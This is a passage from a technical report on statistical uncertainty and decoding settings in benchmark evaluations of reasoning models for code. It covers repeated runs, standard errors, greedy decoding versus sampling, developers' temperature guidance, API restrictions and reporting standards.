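$$n \ge \left(\frac{z\,s}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, and z is 1.645 for 90% confidence. With s = 6 points and a margin of one point, the formula gives 98 runs. Sun and colleagues arrived at 73 to 116 runs for AIME 2024 but only 14 to 28 for a science benchmark with 198 questions.

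Running a test more times doesn't correct for differences in how the test is set up. Scores changed by up to 3.9 points between versions of the AIME problems that handled diagrams differently. On the multiple-choice science questions, reordering the options or moving the correct answer usually changed scores by more than five points.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated runs on a wider range of tasks, including 100 HumanEval problems. It compared 12 models that answered directly and, in a separate test on the small chat model GPT-4.1 Nano, 10 reasoning strategies, such as searching through several partial solutions. It ran each model and strategy 30 times per task. On one question-answering task, the best strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of the paired runs. Across all tasks, the typical 95% confidence interval was about 5 points wide with three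 runs, 2 to 3 points with ten and under 2 points with thirty.

They also found that scores varied about as much at T = 0 as at T = 0.7, and concluded that random token choice can't be the main cause of the variation. This is weak evidence about reasoning models that write programs, because the test again used only GPT-4.1 Nano, through a commercial service, and covered an arithmetic game, science problems and sonnets. The strategies also made many calls to the model, so a small change in one answer could change everything that followed.

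### Two sources of uncertainty

Repeated runs on the same problems reveal only part of the uncertainty in a score. A benchmark's problems are themselves a selection, and a different selection of similar difficulty would give a different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems as a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection and separates the two sources. For N problems with K attempts each, the variance of the score is

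$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\operatorname{Var}(P_q) + \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[P_q(1-P_q)\big]}{K}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets measures how much the success rate P_q differs between problems. The second is the variance of a single attempt at a given problem, averaged over the problems and divided by the number of attempts. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error.

With greedy decoding, every success rate is 0 or 1, so the second term disappears. If a model solves 60% of 175 problems, the standard error from the choice of problems alone is

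$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{175}} \approx 0.037$$

or 3.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 times as wide on each side and runs from about 53% to 67%. Running the model again with greedy decoding doesn't make it any narrower.

To compare this with sampling, suppose that a model always solves 70 of the 175 problems, never solves 35, and solves each of the other 70 in half of its attempts. Its average is again 60%. Suppose also that greedy decoding solves half of the uncertain problems. The standard errors in percentage points are:

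| Decoding | From the choice of problems | From randomness within problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3.7 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Sampling, 1 attempt | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Sampling, 2 attempts | 2.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Sampling, 10 attempts | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.9 |

A greedy run and a single sampled run have the same total variance. Greedy decoding removes the randomness within each problem, but it increases the variation between problems because each uncertain problem is now either always solved or always failed. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance. In one of his examples, success rates on true/false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and greedy decoding triples the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

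Extra sampled attempts reduce the total standard error, with diminishing returns. In this example, only adding more problems could bring it below 2.8 points. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so ten attempts at 175 problems are not equivalent to 1,750 independent results. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 1.2 points, less than half the correct figure.

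Someone who cares only about these 175 problems can ignore the first column. Greedy decoding then has no run-to-run error, provided that the software repeats it exactly, while a single sampled run has an error of 2.4 points. But if people will use the model with sampling, what matters is the average success rate over many paths, and the greedy score estimates this from only one path per problem. When the greedy path on each uncertain problem is as likely to succeed as a sampled one, that estimate is typically wrong by the same 2.4 points. Repeating the greedy run can't reveal this error, whereas averaging ten sampled attempts per problem reduces it to 0.8. Loops can also bias the greedy score, as they probably did on AIME.

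### Comparing the two rules problem by problem

Anyone testing whether greedy decoding lowers accuracy should run both rules on the same problems and compare the results for each problem. If d_q is the greedy result on problem q minus the average of the sampled results, the standard error of the overall difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d_q)}{N}}$$

Both scores tend to be lower on hard problems and higher on easy ones, so much of the variation between problems cancels out in their difference. In the imaginary benchmark, d_q is zero on the 105 problems that the model always or never solves. With ten sampled attempts, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points. An evaluator with only the two averages would have to combine their standard errors of 3.7 and 2.9, which gives 4.7 points. A six-point difference would then look like chance, although comparing the scores problem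 by problem would show that it probably isn't.

Roush and colleagues measured a gap of 5.7 points between top-p and the nearly greedy rule P-less for Qwen3.6-27B. From the averages alone, the standard error of the difference would be at least 3.8 points, so the gap would not be statistically significant. Only comparing the paired attempts showed that it was unlikely to be due to chance.

Even paired comparisons can miss small effects. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that an experiment will detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. This difference is about 2.8 times the standard error, or 7 points for the imaginary benchmark. In his own 198-question example, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 970 questions under similar assumptions,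 even with no randomness within questions. BigCodeBench is large enough for that, but a study of 175 contest problems that finds no difference between greedy decoding and sampling can't rule out a loss of several points.

Translating the same problems into more programming languages adds less information than the increase in the number of problems suggests. Miller measured the same effect on a mathematics benchmark with 250 questions in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and grouping the versions of each question raised it to 1.62. The twelve-language version of LiveCodeBench that Ivanova and colleagues built needs the same correction when its results are averaged over languages.

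## Developer guidance and evaluation reports: what decoding information should be stated

Most developers of reasoning models advise against greedy decoding, and several no longer let outside users choose it. Their documents are good evidence of what they recommend and what their software allows, but weaker evidence that greedy decoding lowers accuracy, because most of the warnings include no measurements.

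### Advice for open models

In *Quickstart*, the guide to its Qwen3 models, Alibaba's Qwen team tells users "DO NOT use greedy decoding" in thinking mode because it can degrade performance and cause endless repetition. The team gives no loop rates or scores, and the same warning covers models of very different sizes. When Ivanova and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.6 to 0.2, Qwen3-8B's score fell by about 4 points and Qwen3-235B-Thinking's did not fall, so the advice probably matters much more for some models than for others. The guide recommends the same settings for the later Thinking-2507 models but has no warning, perhaps because these models loop less or perhaps only because the page was rewritten.

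| Model | Recommended or default temperature | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.6 (range 0.5 to 0.7) | – |
| Qwen3, thinking mode | 0.6 | top-p 0.95, top-k 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking mode | 1.0 | top-p 0.95, top-k 20 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.0 | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.0 | top-p 1.0 |

The Qwen3.8 row comes from Interfaze's *Qwen3.8 27B*, a copy of Qwen's notes. The gpt-oss row comes from *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* by Arthur (2026), who followed OpenAI's guidance. Qwen's recommended temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.0 between model generations. The difference may not matter much for code, since Roush and colleagues measured 62.0% and 60.9% accuracy for Qwen3.8-27B at these two temperatures with top-p at 0.95.

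In its paper on R1, DeepSeek-AI reported that greedy decoding led to more repetition and made scores vary a lot between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. The developers therefore sampled instead, at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95, typically 4 to 64 times per question, and reported the average as pass@1. The usage notes for *DeepSeek-R1* give the same advice to outside evaluators and recommend averaging several tests.

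The second reason would apply even if greedy decoding were just as accurate on average. A small change in the model can turn a greedy success into a failure, which makes it hard for a developer comparing checkpoints to tell whether training helped. Averaging over samples reduces this problem, but it takes many of them. *Light-R1* (2025), which describes another reasoning model, reports that scores differed by more than 3 points between runs with 16 or fewer responses per question, and by about 1 point with 64.

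Some researchers still prefer greedy decoding. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it for the main results, to avoid overestimating performance and to keep the work reproducible. Both the new model and its base model nevertheless scored higher when sampled 32 times at T = 0.6, mainly because their output was less repetitive. The paper also gives one sampling setting as "top-k=0.95", which must be a typo for top-p.

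Users' reports sometimes contradict developers' advice. In AI Studio, Google recommends a temperature of 1.0 for Gemini 3 and warns that lower values may affect reasoning. In the forum post *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a user objects that the model makes unrequested changes to code and introduces bugs at 1.0. Neither Google nor the user offers measurements. In *3DCodeBench*, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro scored about the same at T = 0, 0.7 and 1, which supports neither a strong warning against low temperatures nor the user's complaint.

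### Interfaces that leave no choice

Evaluators cannot compare greedy decoding with sampling on many commercial models. OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none". The same rule applies to the option that returns token probabilities, so outsiders also can't check how close the second-ranked token was to the first.

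| Model | What happens to a requested temperature | Greedy reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI does not support it | unavailable |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI supports it only with reasoning off | unavailable |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | any value except the default causes an error | unavailable |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | some values cause an error, and users should omit it | apparently unavailable |
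| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | the service ignores it | unavailable |
| Kimi K2.6 | users cannot change it | unavailable |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss on one's own hardware | the software applies it | available |

The Claude rows are based on LiteLLM, a software package that connects to many model services, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, also fixes the number of answers per request at one for Kimi K2.6, so an evaluator has to send a separate request for each attempt.

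These restrictions have existed for some time. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user's table lists o3-mini and o4-mini among the reasoning models that accept no sampling settings. According to an error message quoted in another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, only the default temperature of 1 is supported. This suggests that the service samples at T = 1, but it doesn't show whether the service also truncates the distribution.

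Gemini's handling of these settings is more troublesome than an error, which would at least prevent a false report. According to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, who cites Google's migration guide, Gemini can accept a request that includes them even though they have no effect. An evaluator who asks for T = 0 therefore gets a normal answer and may publish it as a greedy result. One rough check is to request T = 2 as well. If the output is just as coherent, the service may be ignoring the setting, though strict truncation could have the same effect.

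When evaluators cannot set the temperature, the main settings they control are reasoning effort and the token budget. Their defaults differ between models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 default to medium effort, Claude Fable 5.2 to high, and Qwen3.8 to "xhigh". A comparison "at default settings" may therefore let one model reason much more than another.

Anthropic counts reasoning tokens towards the output limit and warns that a request with a small limit can end before the model has written any text. The service labels this overflow with a stop reason, so evaluators can report an overflow rate for a commercial model even if they don't know its temperature. To report a loop rate, they also need access to the trace.

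### What published scores leave out

Developers usually report more about how they sampled than about how precise the result is. DeepSeek-AI reported 65.9% for R1 on LiveCodeBench problems dated August 2024 to January 2025, and gave the temperature, the top-p value and the limit of 32,768 tokens. However, it didn't state how many attempts it used for this score, only that the number was "typically between 4 and 64" across all the benchmarks.

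Qwen's page for its Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking model lists a score of 68.7% on LiveCodeBench problems from February to May 2025. The page includes recommended sampling settings but not the number of attempts or a margin of error. Qwen suggests 32,768 output tokens for most queries and 81,920 for benchmarks built from difficult contest problems. An evaluator who runs such a benchmark with the recommended temperature but the smaller token limit is following only part of this advice, and the limit may matter more than the temperature if the model often runs out of tokens.

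A score can be accurate even when disclosure is incomplete. The same page gives 74.1% for Qwen3-235B-Thinking and 60.6% for Qwen3-32B. Ivanova and colleagues measured similar scores, 74.0% and 58.6%, at T = 0.6 on problems from the same months. But without the number of attempts or a margin of error, readers can't judge whether Qwen3-Next's 2.7-point lead over a smaller Qwen model on that page is real.

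Scores on the same benchmark can also come from different decoding settings. Jain and colleagues used T = 0.2 when they introduced LiveCodeBench, whereas DeepSeek recommends 0.6. Ivanova and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's scores differed by 6.5 points between these temperatures.

NVIDIA discloses more than most developers. In the presentation *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*, Chlebus says the company publishes its full evaluation configurations, including prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules, starting with the model Nemotron 3 Nano. Chlebus also asks whether an evaluator scores a cut-off response as zero or excludes it.

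Whether an evaluation counts unfinished attempts can affect the score more than any choice of temperature. Roush and colleagues measured a best score of 52.9% for Qwen3.6-27B, which would have been at least 94% if they had dropped the unfinished attempts.

### Official guidance

In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices that it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages as choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

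More specific advice followed in July from a group of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and is aimed at outside evaluators. It asks them to:

- document and justify temperature, top-p and top-k
- report reasoning effort and the company that served the model
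- run several trials per problem and state how they combined the results
- give standard errors or confidence intervals
- keep full logs, with the model version and the version of the evaluation code

The guidance also notes that outputs can vary at temperature zero. It warns that two providers may offer the same model with different context lengths or quantization, and suggests comparing a small trial with published scores to catch a badly configured model. These are sensible requirements for almost any evaluation. Evaluations of long reasoning traces also need to report overflow, loops and the order in which the software applies its sampling rules, none of which has a separate entry in the list.

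NIST's *New Report*, which introduces its publication AI 800-3, warns that common analyses can mix up different notions of performance or fail to measure uncertainty accurately. An evaluation report should therefore state whether its error bar includes uncertainty from the choice of problems.

### What to report

The following list combines the official advice with what the measurements on reasoning models suggest.

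| Information | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Temperature, truncation rule, penalties and their order | The same values can leave different tokens available |
| Attempts per problem and the meaning of pass@1 | One greedy attempt and an average of ten samples share a name |
| Token budget, and whether it covers both trace and program | A larger budget can turn failures into successes |
| Overflow rate and how the evaluator scored these attempts | Unfinished reasoning and wrong programs need different remedies |
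| Loop rate and the test for a loop | Stricter tests find fewer loops |
| Trace length, separately for finished and unfinished attempts | An average over both depends on the budget |
| Model version, provider and software version | A provider can change or quantize a model |
| Number format and hardware | Rounding can change even a greedy trace |
| Reasoning effort | Defaults differ between models |
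| Uncertainty and what it covers | A small difference may be due to chance |

The order in which an engine applies its sampling operations is worth reporting because it can determine whether a model escapes a loop. *Sampling parameters*, the documentation for one engine that runs models, lists the order as temperature, top-k, top-p or min-p, and then any penalties for repeated tokens. Suppose a looping model gives the next repeated token a probability of 99%. Top-p at 0.95 removes every alternative, so a penalty applied afterwards can't change which token is chosen. An engine that applied the penalty first could break the loop with the same parameter values.

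Penalties can also change which token greedy decoding picks. If the software lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, T = 0 picks the token with the highest logit after the penalty, which may not be the model's most probable token. Programs have to repeat variable names and brackets, so a strong penalty could damage the code even if it improves the trace. Qwen suggests a presence penalty, a flat deduction for any token already used, between 0 and 2 to reduce endless repetition, but says higher values may cause language mixing and slightly worse performance.

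*Beyond Sharpening* shows why reports need a separate figure for overflow, the share of responses that reach the token limit without an answer. The paper introduces a training method aimed at these responses. With greedy decoding, the method scored 5.2 to 7.0 points above GRPO. At a limit of 8,192 tokens, it reduced the share of cut-off responses from 25.4% to 16.9%. When the researchers forced an answer at the limit, the difference between the methods was −0.5 points in one run and +0.2 in the other. The training had taught the model to finish on time, which is useful, but the accuracy gain alone would have looked like better reasoning. A report should therefore state whether the software forced an answer at the limit. Qwen's sample code for a limited thinking budget, for example, does force one.

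Measuring trace length requires repeated runs as much as measuring accuracy does. Arthur compared how many reasoning tokens models used on each of 160 everyday reasoning questions with how long people took to answer. For gpt-oss-20b, the correlation was 0.41 with one greedy run and 0.55 with the average of 25 runs at T = 1. The improvement may come from averaging rather than from the temperature, since a single trace is a noisy measure of how hard a question is. The sampled estimate took 8 to 19 runs to stabilize, depending on the model.

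Here is an inadequate results line, with invented numbers:

> Model X: 58.4% pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, temperature 0.6.

A complete version of the same invented result could read:

> Model X (March 2026 weights, high reasoning effort) scored 58.4% pass@1 on 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, version 6, averaged over 10 sampled attempts per problem. The standard error is 2.9 points, including uncertainty from the choice of problems. Sampling used a temperature of 0.6, then top-p 0.95, with no penalties. Each attempt had a limit of 32,768 tokens for the trace and program combined. The 14% of attempts that exceeded this limit were cut off and counted as failures. Of all attempts, 11% looped, repeating the same 30 tokens at least 20 times. Finished traces had a median length of 11,200 tokens. The model ran in BF16 on four A100 GPUs, using vLLM 0.12.0.

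A reader can work out from the longer version, but not the shorter one, that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 64% and that 68% of the finished attempts were correct. If every overflowing attempt had ended in a correct program, the score would have been 72.4%, so a larger budget could add at most 14 points unless it also changed the attempts that finished. The loop rate suggests that much of this gain is unattainable, because a looping model would probably use up a larger budget too.

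Most of this information is easy to collect because the software already records token counts and the reason each response ended. A shared file format could make results easier to compare, but only if it has fields for these details as well as the benchmark, score, date and link. Running extra attempts costs more. At Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, ten attempts at each of 175 problems would cost about $2,100 if each attempt used 30,000 tokens.

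### One setting for every model, or a different one for each

Besides documenting the settings, evaluators comparing models must decide whether to use the same settings for every model, follow each developer's recommendation, or tune the settings for each model. The International Network wants every model scored the same way but lets the settings for generating answers depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

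A common setting shows how models compare under identical decoding. It sounds like the fairest option, but the same temperature can suit one model and harm another. The Python results of Ivanova and colleagues include a clear case:

| Temperature | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Qwen3-32B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 66.3% | 57.6% | 8.7 points |
| 0.6 | 66.6% | 58.6% | 8.0 points |
| 1 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 0.8 points |

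An evaluator who chose T = 1 for both models would conclude that they were about equally good. A common setting works better for comparing two versions of the same model, or for studying decoding itself. Evaluators can't use one when a comparison includes a commercial model whose temperature only the company can set.

Testing at the recommended settings answers the more practical question of how well a model performs when people use it as its developer intends. In the table, the recommended setting is T = 0.6 for both models, and the difference is 8.0 points. Recommendations are not always clear, however. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the user PhilippeEiffel points out that the page for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gives two different sets of values for reasoning tasks in non-thinking mode, one with top-p 0.95 and top-k 20, the other with top-p 1.0 and top-k 40. A report should therefore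 list the actual values instead of just saying "recommended settings".

Tuning the decoding settings is the right choice for finding out how well a model can do, for example when a safety evaluator is testing for a dangerous ability. The tuning has to use different problems from the final test, because choosing the highest score favors lucky runs. If five temperatures are equally good and each run has a random error of 2.4 points, the best of the five scores will be about 2.8 points too high on average.

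A small benchmark has few problems to spare for tuning. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the problems for tuning and the rest for the reported score, but it says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. If a quarter of 175 problems were kept for the reported score, that would be 44 problems, and a score of 60% would have a standard error of about 7.4 points. For LiveCodeBench, tuning on older problems and reporting the score on newer ones would make more sense. The older problems may have appeared in the model's training data, so the best temperature for them might not be the best for the newer ones, but the reported score would still be valid.

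For most comparisons of reasoning models on code, the developers' recommended settings, including the token budget, are the best main condition. Where the software allows it, a second run with every model at the same temperature can show whether the ranking depends on the choice of temperature.

Greedy decoding remains reasonable for chat models that write short programs, where the measured differences on BigCodeBench were at most 0.18 points. It also suits tests of whether a software update has changed a model's output, if the arithmetic is repeatable, and it can help compare training methods that change a model's confidence. If people will run a model with greedy decoding, the evaluation should use it too. For models that write long traces, developers should always report overflow and loop rates alongside the greedy score.
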